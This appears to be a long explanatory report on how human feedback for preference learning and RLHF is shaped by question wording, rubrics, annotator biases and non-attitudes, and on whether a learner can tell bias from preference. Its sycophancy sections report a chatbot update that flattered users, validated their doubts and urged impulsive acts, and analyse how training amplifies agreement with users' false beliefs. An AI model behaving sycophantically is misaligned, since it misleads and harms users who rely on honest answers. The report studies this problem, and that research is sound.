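Showing people the score worked well, but a real developer couldn't do this, because calculating the score requires the reward function the system is meant to learn. Training people is more practical, but regret training didn't carry over to a new game. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. People in the control groups also followed regret more often than partial return, which left less room for improvement.

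In the wording experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider both the points earned so far and the prospects at the end of the path, but the question significantly moved answers towards regret. A developer's choice of wording may therefore shift people's answers in a direction the developer didn't intend.

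Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed scores. The statistical tests treated every answer as independent, although each person gave about 50, so the results are less certain than they look.

In most cases, the influenced answers also produced better reward functions. Training in partial return got people to follow that formula but didn't improve the reward functions, apparently because of the questions the researchers had chosen. In most questions, people compared two paths of three moves each. If every move earned an extra two points, both totals would rise by six and people would make the same choices, so the researchers couldn't tell from these comparisons whether a move loses a point or earns one. An agent that earns points for moving may do best by never reaching the destination. The learned reward functions improved when the researchers added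 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early.

### Did this leave people's goals alone?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method doesn't seek to alter a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to answer questions. In the game, this is close to true by design, because the researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and excluded people who didn't understand them well enough. They never measured what people valued before and after the training, because they had assigned the goal themselves.

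Each kind of training mainly improved how well people's answers fit its own target, either partial return or regret. The researchers argue that if the training had simply taught people the scoring rules more thoroughly, their answers should have fit both targets better. This is a good argument, but they accept that the effects may be partly mixed. Only one of 11 people in the regret training was excluded for failing the checks on understanding and attention, compared with nine of 19 in the control group, so learning to calculate regret may also have helped people understand the game.

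The researchers also asked trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". Ratings averaged 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. People trained in partial return still followed it in about three-quarters of their answers. Their goal may well have stayed the same, but some of their answers probably no longer expressed their own view of which path was better.

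The claim hasn't been tested on people with goals of their own. Dandekar and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can form preferences while answering questions about them. If so, repeatedly asking the traveller about immediate enjoyment might change what they want from the day. An experiment that assigns people a goal can't rule this out.

### Instructions, principles and rubrics

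Chatbot developers tell annotators fairly openly what to value. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, describes how they set objectives in advance, such as being helpful, refusing illegal requests and not spreading misinformation, and then use human ratings to help train the model towards them. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that the resulting data are neither free-form nor pluralistic, because developers tell annotators beforehand how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements.

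How much developers' influence on the answers matters depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide independent evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they can have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

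A small change in wording can change the role annotators take on. "Which best fits company policy?" invites them to guess what the developer would say. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" invites them to give evidence about other people. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" invites them to decide what the system should be able to produce.

Developers can also steer annotators through quality control. Some compare annotators' answers with "gold" labels that the developers wrote themselves. This catches careless or inconsistent annotators, but it also penalises anyone who understands the task and disagrees with the developer. Developers also influence the results when they combine answers. If seven annotators out of ten call a response harmful, a developer can give it a score of 70% or record it simply as harmful, in which case the three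 dissenting answers have no effect on training.

Some methods replace part of the human judgement with written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of responses against these principles. The original version used the model's comparisons to reduce harm, but used human comparisons to improve helpfulness.

A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for a good response, and a person or a model scores the response on each one. A simple rubric combines the scores as

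reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where each s is a score and each w is the weight of that criterion. Suppose one response scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while another scores 7 and 8. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, the first response wins by 8.0 to 7.2. With equal weights, the second wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The graders' scores are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights decides the winner.

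In most such systems, principles and rubrics increase the developer's influence, because the developer writes them and sets the weights. Annotators still have some influence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and often disagree. They also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach an AI system the norms they wanted it to have. When a language model does the grading, this discretion passes to the model and, indirectly, to the developer who trained or chose it.

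Written rules can also give users more influence. For example, the interface tool GUIDE rewrote its style rules to reflect each designer's edits. Rules are also easier to inspect than thousands of comparisons, provided that developers publish them and explain how they use them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how leading laboratories now balance human comparisons against written rules. D'Alonzo and colleagues studied OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, and concluded that current disclosures about RLHF do not give enough information to evaluate the finished systems meaningfully from a range of viewpoints.

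Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the most suitable role for each. The planning app's developer could likewise set the safety rules and check opening times against reliable sources, but let the traveller decide whether a morning on the coast is worth more than one in the museum.

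## Which behavioural biases distort human feedback?

Even when a developer asks the right person a fair question, the answer can misrepresent what that person wants. Some errors are random, like clicking the wrong button, and matter less as more answers come in. Others, like a traveller's tendency to choose the first trip on the screen, push answers in the same direction.

### Why more answers don't cure a bias

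Suppose careful annotators compare two chatbot responses, A and B, and choose A 49% of the time, so B is slightly better by their standards. Now suppose a fifth of all the answers come from people who click at random. The share choosing A becomes

0.8 × 49% + 0.2 × 50% = 49.2%

The gap has shrunk, but B is still ahead. With 100,000 answers, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed share and the true share) is about 0.16 percentage points, so the developer can be confident that B is better.

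Suppose instead that a fifth of the answers come from people in a mood that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. The share is then

0.8 × 49% + 0.2 × 64% = 52%

Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 5 points to half a point, so a developer who couldn't tell which response was better will now confidently pick the wrong one.

The figures of a fifth and 15 points are illustrations, not measurements, from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). The paper adds that annotators who share working conditions may also share errors. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of annotators by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent annotators.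 The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but it makes the average much less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent annotators.

### Judging by what came before

People often judge an option against what they saw earlier, a bias called anchoring. Some designers in the virtual-reality experiment anchored their search on an early idea, and anchoring can also affect ratings.

*The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) studied two professional 3D artists who used a preference-learning tool in their daily work for three months. The tool simplified 3D models by removing polygons, the small flat faces that make up a model's surface. In each round it showed four simplified versions, and the artist rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"), or gave a 0 to skip a faulty one. The tool turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and used preferential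 Bayesian optimisation to produce the next four versions.

The artists began 549 sessions and ended 415 of them after the first round, without asking the tool to optimise anything. Only 16 of the other 134 sessions, or 11.9%, produced a satisfactory result.

Some of the ratings contradicted each other. In one round, an artist rated two identical versions of a head 4 and 1, and a different version 3. The same head was therefore both better and worse than the version rated 3. No utility function for heads can fit these preferences. In an interview, one artist said his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before, and that he tended to call one version in every round terrible.

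Turning ratings into comparisons cancels out a general shift in an artist's standards, but it doesn't correct for a habit of calling one version terrible, because that version then loses the comparison even when all four are equally good. Comparisons don't prevent oversights either. One artist gave top marks to a wheel with faulty geometry on the back because the tool showed it from the front.

Ou and colleagues then ran a lab study with 20 people, 16 of whom had no experience in 3D modelling. Each person did ten sessions with simpler models, and the researchers stopped any session that reached the 11th round. Of the 200 sessions, 97 ended with a satisfactory result. If the tool was learning what people wanted, ratings should have risen over a session, but the average rose significantly in only four of the 79 sessions that lasted at least four rounds. Those 79 exclude sessions in which people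 were satisfied early, so they make the tool look worse than it was.

Ou and colleagues think the failures probably began with human error, but acknowledge that they found only correlations. The tool had to tune nine settings from a handful of ratings, so it might have struggled even with a perfectly consistent artist. For future work, the researchers suggest running it on simulated ratings with a known amount of error, which would help show how much the artists' inconsistency contributed. One artist also said he had sometimes changed his objective partway through, which is a change of goal rather than a bias.

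Short-sighted judgement causes a different kind of error. Suppose the traveller watches previews of two three-hour trips. The hours of the coastal walk are worth 3, 3 and 0 to them, and the hours at the museum are worth 0, 1 and 4, so the walk is better, with a total of 6 against 5. But if the last hour is freshest in their mind, they might give it full weight, the middle hour half and the first hour a quarter. The museum would then score 4.5 and the walk 2.25. People can also leave out consequences that haven't happened yet. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice right after reading it doesn't know whether the advice will work.

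### Answers without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no existing preference for these biases to distort. They draw on survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, which researchers call non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

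Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from those that contain no information about a person's values to those that contain a lot. They divide them into four kinds, which they used to classify 44 contradictory pairs of ratings:

| Kind of answer | What produced it | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
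| Constructed preference | The person formed a judgement on the spot | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real taste or value, even if it isn't yet firm | Use it for training | 1 |

They propose four tests for telling these apart: repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and checking whether someone's answers to related questions fit together. None of the tests catches people who interpret a question differently from each other but consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every test.

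The 44 cases came from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In each case, one person gave the same response scores that differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find.

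These examples don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at contradictory ratings. They also classified those ratings partly by whether they could imagine a plausible preference about the content. They couldn't imagine one for greetings, so they were almost certain to classify contradictory ratings of greetings as non-attitudes.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

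Two of these pairs illustrate the difference between noise and bias. One pair contained two versions of a question about how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people rated the two versions very differently, but in both directions, so the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair was about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of people, about 24%, rated the versions very differently, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would have cancelled out the disagreement over the app but not the 15-point gap for the reactor. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in meaning, since one version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power.

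Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that random utility models already allow for inconsistency. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts because different considerations come to mind, the model can reasonably represent this as a weak preference for A. They accept this for many constructed preferences, but worry that the same model would also represent a non-attitude, or a reaction to wording, as a preference. Non-attitudes would do little harm if people without an opinion picked at random, but their answers often depend on the wording or some other cue.

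### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

Developers could drop inconsistent annotators, but this can change which prompts are judged harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive.

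However, their filter doesn't check whether people repeat their answers. It groups prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculates for each person

inconsistency ratio = (variance of ratings within a theme) / (variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings)

A low ratio means someone rates everything in a theme about the same. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts at 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90. Another rates them at 20, 90, 30, 85 and 25, because only two seem to threaten a real person. If random selections of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.01 and 0.95. The second annotator looks much less consistent but might give the same ratings next week. Dropping that person would remove a considered view and raise the average rating from 70 to 90.

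The filter may therefore favour people who see a whole theme as harmful over people who draw distinctions within it. This could explain at least part of the 13-point difference, even if no annotator was careless.

The flips are also hard to interpret because some prompts were probably so close to the cut-off for harm, a rating of 50, that any change in the group of voters could flip the verdict. The flips came from simulated votes by five annotators. Verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, but also for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

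Age, education, politics and religion barely predicted people's ratios, so the filter probably doesn't exclude one demographic group. But it could still remove a minority view shared by people from different groups. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Repeating questions would be a better test. Someone who gives the same unusual rating in two sessions probably means it, while someone whose rating for the same item jumps from 10 to 100 probably has no firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. But a developer who kept only consistent annotators would also keep their consistent biases, such as always preferring the longer response.

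### Length, fatigue and mood

A preference for long responses can start with the annotators or with the reward model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on methods for making advanced AI safe, cites evidence that reward models favour longer responses even when they are no better, and suggests that people may do the same. The paper also describes how the two biases can combine. Annotators who are tired, unmotivated or unable to judge the content may use length as a shortcut. The reward model then learns a stronger link between length and approval, and training exploits it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a similar problem with confidence, in which people prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent.

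If this is right, fatigue biases choices as well as adding noise. A lower β can represent a tired annotator who chooses more randomly, but not one who reliably chooses the longer response even when it is worse. Under the standard choice model, such consistent choices would imply a strong preference.

Mood might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long periods of stressful work could change what annotators reward. They predict that distressed annotators will favour responses that immediately acknowledge emotions, offer unconditional validation, and are slow to move on to advice.

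The paper contributes definitions, a mathematical model, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of annotators, so its account is a hypothesis. The evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reports describe repeated exposure to disturbing material, high workloads and little support. Much less public evidence covers people who compare chatbot responses, although some of them may also do moderation or safety labelling, or see distressing prompts in their comparisons.

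The most direct test would be to check whether annotators choose validating responses more often as their exposure to disturbing content builds up. The hypothesis would look weaker if their choices stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions. This test requires records of individual annotators' work, which only AI companies and their contractors have. Outsiders could test whether chatbots become especially validating when users are distressed, but a company might have designed its chatbot to do that.

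### When people reward agreement

The evidence is better for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

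OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy before deployment, and its trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and later described this as "the wrong call". The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably shared the bias of the new reward signal.

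This case shows how biased feedback can get through a developer's checks, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also said ChatGPT's memory of users can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly people reward agreement in three large datasets. A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 examples checked by human graders, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of most graders 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

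| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the user | Real users of a public site | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is harmless because the user was right. This suggests that people don't always reward flattery. But the Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is large, and Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, because real users judged the responses. The datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

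Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of sycophancy besides feedback. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### How training can amplify a small bias

A modest bias in feedback can still have a large effect on a chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the standard form of RLHF, in which training raises the reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing response A rather than B by

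e^((reward of A − reward of B) / penalty strength)

Suppose response A agrees with a user's false belief, response B corrects it, and annotators choose between them as in the example at the start of this section. Without the bias, they choose A 49% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model scores B 0.04 higher than A. With the bias, they choose A 52% of the time, and the model scores A 0.08 higher than B. If the language model originally agreed 20% of the time and the penalty strength is 0.1, training on the unbiased answers would lower that rate to about 14%, while training on the biased answers would raise it to about 36%.

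The effect also depends on how unsure the model was to begin with. If it originally agreed only 1% of the time, the same biased answers would raise this to just over 2%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because the researchers told the language model which side to take, the responses may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

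They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common when the reward model favoured agreement, and less common when it favoured correction. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model has.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people judge responses to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but nobody has yet tested it by having both the prompt writers and independent annotators judge the same responses.

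### Do simulated errors resemble real ones?

Researchers often test preference-learning methods on simulated people, because these can answer thousands of questions and their true goals are known. One benchmark, B-Pref, includes simulated people who make mistakes, skip comparisons, or give more weight to what they saw most recently. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call it a promising step but object that its errors are not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. A method could handle these errors well and still fail with real people, who might rate one option in every round as terrible or change their choice when a clearly worse third option (a decoy) is added.

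Lindner and El-Assady argue that a model of human feedback must be personal, contextual and dynamic, meaning that it should allow for differences in personality and expertise, for the setting in which people answer, and for changes in their knowledge, energy and motivation. Their paper raises research questions and reports no experiments. They admit that simple models are popular because they make learning easier, and that more realistic ones will probably make it harder.

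Later evidence supports the contextual part most clearly. Rewording a prompt about a reactor moved the average rating by 15 points, and people's apparent preference for agreement varied widely between datasets. The dynamic part is plausible. One of the 3D artists said it was frustrating to see flawed versions after a partly good one, but there is still little direct evidence of how feedback changes over a long annotation job.

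People clearly differ in their biases, but these differences may be hard to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues found that psychological traits were only slightly better than demographic ones at predicting who would be inconsistent, and neither predicted it well. If other biases are like this, developers can't use a questionnaire about personality or background to work out how to correct someone's answers. They would have to learn each person's biases from the answers themselves, which are often also the only evidence of what that person wants.

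## Can a learner tell a bias from a preference?

A learner that tries to correct for bias has to infer both what a person wants and how the person turns those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of a person's behaviour can't determine both, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

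### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

Suppose the traveller drives to the coast every free Saturday. Here are three explanations:

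- The traveller likes the coast and plans well.
- The traveller hates the coast and always picks the worst trip by their own standards.
- The traveller wants nothing in particular and has a fixed habit of driving to the coast.

In the second explanation, the reward function is −R. The planner is −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. The two minus signs cancel:

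(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Habit also fits the behaviour, because a planner that ignores the reward function behaves the same way whatever the reward function is. Any reward function is therefore compatible with any behaviour.

This is worse than the ambiguity IRL researchers usually face. As an example of the usual kind, suppose a learner suspects that the traveller gains 5 points for boarding the bus into town and loses 5 for leaving town. Ignoring discounting, the points cancel over any trip that ends back at home, so the traveller's usual trips don't show whether the traveller has these rewards. But if the bus company reroutes the bus so that it no longer goes to town, a traveller who cared about boarding it will still get on, and one who only wanted to reach the town won't. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that watching someone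 in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant.

That proof assumes the observer knows how the person plans. Without this knowledge, new environments don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the three explanations still predict the same behavior in all of them.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose

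Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any explanation contains a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The habit explanation is about that short, because it consists of the same program plus a line stating that the traveller wants nothing. The traveller who hates the coast is no harder to describe than the one who likes it, because a program that searches for the lowest score is as long as one that searches for the highest, and a list of dislikes is as long as a list of likes.

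Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable takes longer to describe than the habit itself, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include such differences.

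They call this part a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. Human behaviour is also complicated. If it comes from wants and biases, the shortest program for the behaviour may have to describe them anyway, and then the reasonable explanation would be about as short as the one based on habit. But this wouldn't rule out the traveller who hates the coast, so the learner could still get the goal exactly backwards.

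*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories always make the same predictions, either will do, and contrasts this with preferences. A planning app has to act on one of its explanations, and the right booking depends on which one is true. If the traveller secretly hates the coast, the app should book anything else.

### Assumptions that break the tie

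To tell a bias from a preference, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people want or what counts as rational. Observation alone can't supply them. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he has four tens. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

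Knowing how Alice reached her decision would help if the observer could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's hand would help too, but only if the observer assumes that people who know the facts usually do what serves their goals. Asking her also requires assumptions, because her answer is more behaviour, and it reveals her goal only if she is honest and knows what she wants. Most of us make these assumptions about each other all the time. The argument therefore leaves preference learning possible, but somebody has to choose the assumptions.

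In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested some of these assumptions on simulated people who moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks, and half also acted partly at random. The learner used a neural network to imitate their planning and assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. It either learned how people plan from tasks with known rewards, or started with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning well for the inferred goal.

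| How the learner treated the person's planning | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is close to a demonstration of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. On new grids, the learner that started from scratch predicted an optimal person's moves correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. The first learner predicted better but learned almost nothing about what people wanted, so a developer who judged the two by their predictions would pick the wrong one.

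The more successful learners weren't clearly practical either. When Shah and colleagues replaced the neural network with an exact planning calculation and assumed near-optimal behaviour, results improved for all six kinds of people who acted without noise, including the biased ones. The exact calculation did far worse with some of the noisy people, collecting less than 10% of the reward in two cases. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning biases and building in what researchers already know about them. They also admit that real people probably have different biases on different tasks, so it would be risky to learn how someone plans from a game with known scores and apply that to their holidays.

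### When quality and length go together

A learner with the right choice model can still fail if two influences on people's answers always appear together. Suppose annotators' utility for a chatbot response is

u = a × quality + b × length

and that in every comparison the better response is one unit better and also one unit longer. Annotators choose it 73% of the time. With β set to 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives a + b = 1, and the data contain nothing else about a or b. The table shows how three ways of splitting the total would affect choices between new pairs.

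| Weight on quality (a) | Weight on length (b) | Chance of choosing a better response of equal length | Chance of choosing a better but shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 27% |

To separate a from b, the developer needs pairs in which quality and length vary independently, rather than more comparisons of the same kind. For example, two responses could have the same content, with one of them wordier. If annotators choose the longer one 62% of the time, b is about 0.5, so a must be about 0.5 too.

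Even so, b isn't necessarily a bias, because some annotators may value thoroughness rather than use length as a shortcut. The experiment measures the effect of length, but the developer has to decide whether a chatbot should respect that effect or correct for it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect, in which showing someone a pair of responses is like giving a patient a treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. To predict choices about new responses, the learner needs data in which every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing. This condition, which they call latent positivity, often fails, or nearly fails, because some features rarely occur together, such as completeness and brevity.

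They tested how much a near failure matters on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated an annotator who cares three times as much about instructions as about truth, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data. They tested the reward models on pairs in which the two scores tended to move in opposite directions. Accuracy was 64.5% when the training scores were uncorrelated and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9.

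Accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs that resembled the training data, so an ordinary test would barely have revealed the problem. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that none of these correlations was perfect, so enough data could in principle have separated the two effects.

A learner can also be misled when people judge answers to their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask chatbots about specialised topics and may also prefer technical answers. The learner may then conclude that specialised questions call for jargon, when it is the experts who like it. Expertise is a confounder here, something that affects both which answers people see and which they choose.

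To study a similar case, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged one set of conversations for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They trained three reward models that were given each annotator's objective. When each objective appeared with only one kind of conversation in training, all three models scored just under 55% on the missing combinations (chance is 50%). All three did better when training included some of those combinations. Discouraging the model from encoding clues about the annotator's objective in its representation of the text also helped, but only when training included some of those combinations.

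The labels for the opposite combinations were synthetic, and developers usually don't know each annotator's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, and consider random assignment of prompts and responses the gold standard. Random assignment removes the link between a person's expertise and the questions they judge. But complete answers would still tend to be longer, so the developer would also have to deliberately vary features such as length.

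### What a run of failures can reveal

Separating quality from length requires control over what people see. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked when an observer needs this control to detect a bias at all. They used a bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error.

Suppose the traveller eats at one of several cafés each day. Each café has a fixed chance of serving a good meal, which the traveller doesn't know. The traveller starts with beliefs about these chances and updates them by Bayes' rule after each meal. The traveller chooses a café by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a chance for each café at random from those beliefs and going to the café with the highest draw. An observer sees where the traveller eats, but not whether the meals are good.

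Biechy and colleagues place the bias between the meal and the belief. The traveller reasons correctly from a distorted experience. In a static bias, the distortion doesn't depend on what the traveller believes. If μ is the true chance of a good meal, u the chance that a good meal seems good and v the chance that a bad one does, the café seems good with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a biased traveller perceives every good meal as good, but also half of the bad ones. A café where 60% of meals are good will then seem good to this traveller 80% of the time. An unbiased traveller would have good meals at the same rate in another town, where the corresponding café really is good 80% of the time. If the two start with the same beliefs, their later beliefs and choices will follow the same probabilities. An observer who sees only choices can't tell the biased traveller in the first town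 from the unbiased one in the second, however long the observer watches. Any test will misclassify at least one of the two types at least half the time. In simulations, several classifiers did no better than guessing.

Missing this bias may not matter much, though. A café with 20% good meals would seem good 60% of the time, so it would still rank below the first. This static bias keeps the cafés in the right order as long as good meals are more likely to seem good than bad ones are. An observer who knew how good the meals actually were could detect the bias, and a planning app might get some of that information from other customers' reviews.

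Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. The more the traveller expects a good meal, the more likely a bad one is to seem good. Biechy and colleagues proved that, under certain starting beliefs, a person with this bias can keep choosing an inferior option forever. In one of their simulations, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

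An observer who can interfere could use this stubbornness to test for bias. Suppose the traveller expects five good meals in six at a favourite café, and the observer arranges 16 bad meals in a row. An unbiased traveller's estimate falls to 5 in 22, or 23%. If all 16 meals seem good to a biased traveller, their estimate rises to 21 in 22, or 95%. The unbiased traveller will probably go elsewhere next time, and the biased one will probably come back. Biechy and colleagues proved that if the bias is strong enough given the starting beliefs, a long enough run of failures makes this single choice of where to eat next as reliable a test as the observer likes.

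In the paper's main simulation, the observer could tell the two types of user apart almost completely after 16 rounds, or after 27 if it had to wait for users to pick the option themselves. The simulated bias was extreme, however. By the paper's formula, a user with the starting belief above would recognise about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for some weaker biases, but as the bias weakened further, the two types' choices became too similar to tell apart.

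Interference doesn't expose every static bias. If a traveller sometimes mistakes good meals for bad ones but never the reverse, they will see arranged failures the same way an unbiased traveller would. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reveal other static biases, and whether observation without interference could reveal confirmation bias.

The proofs also assume that the observer knows how users learn and choose. Real people may return out of habit, or their goals may change. A traveller who goes back after 16 bad meals because they love the view would fail the test even if they judged every meal correctly. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that so many failures would drive real users away, and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests, run with people's consent, that use counter-evidence people can check.

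### Looking for particular biases

A learner can do more without interfering if it starts with a short list of biases to look for. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that considers false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

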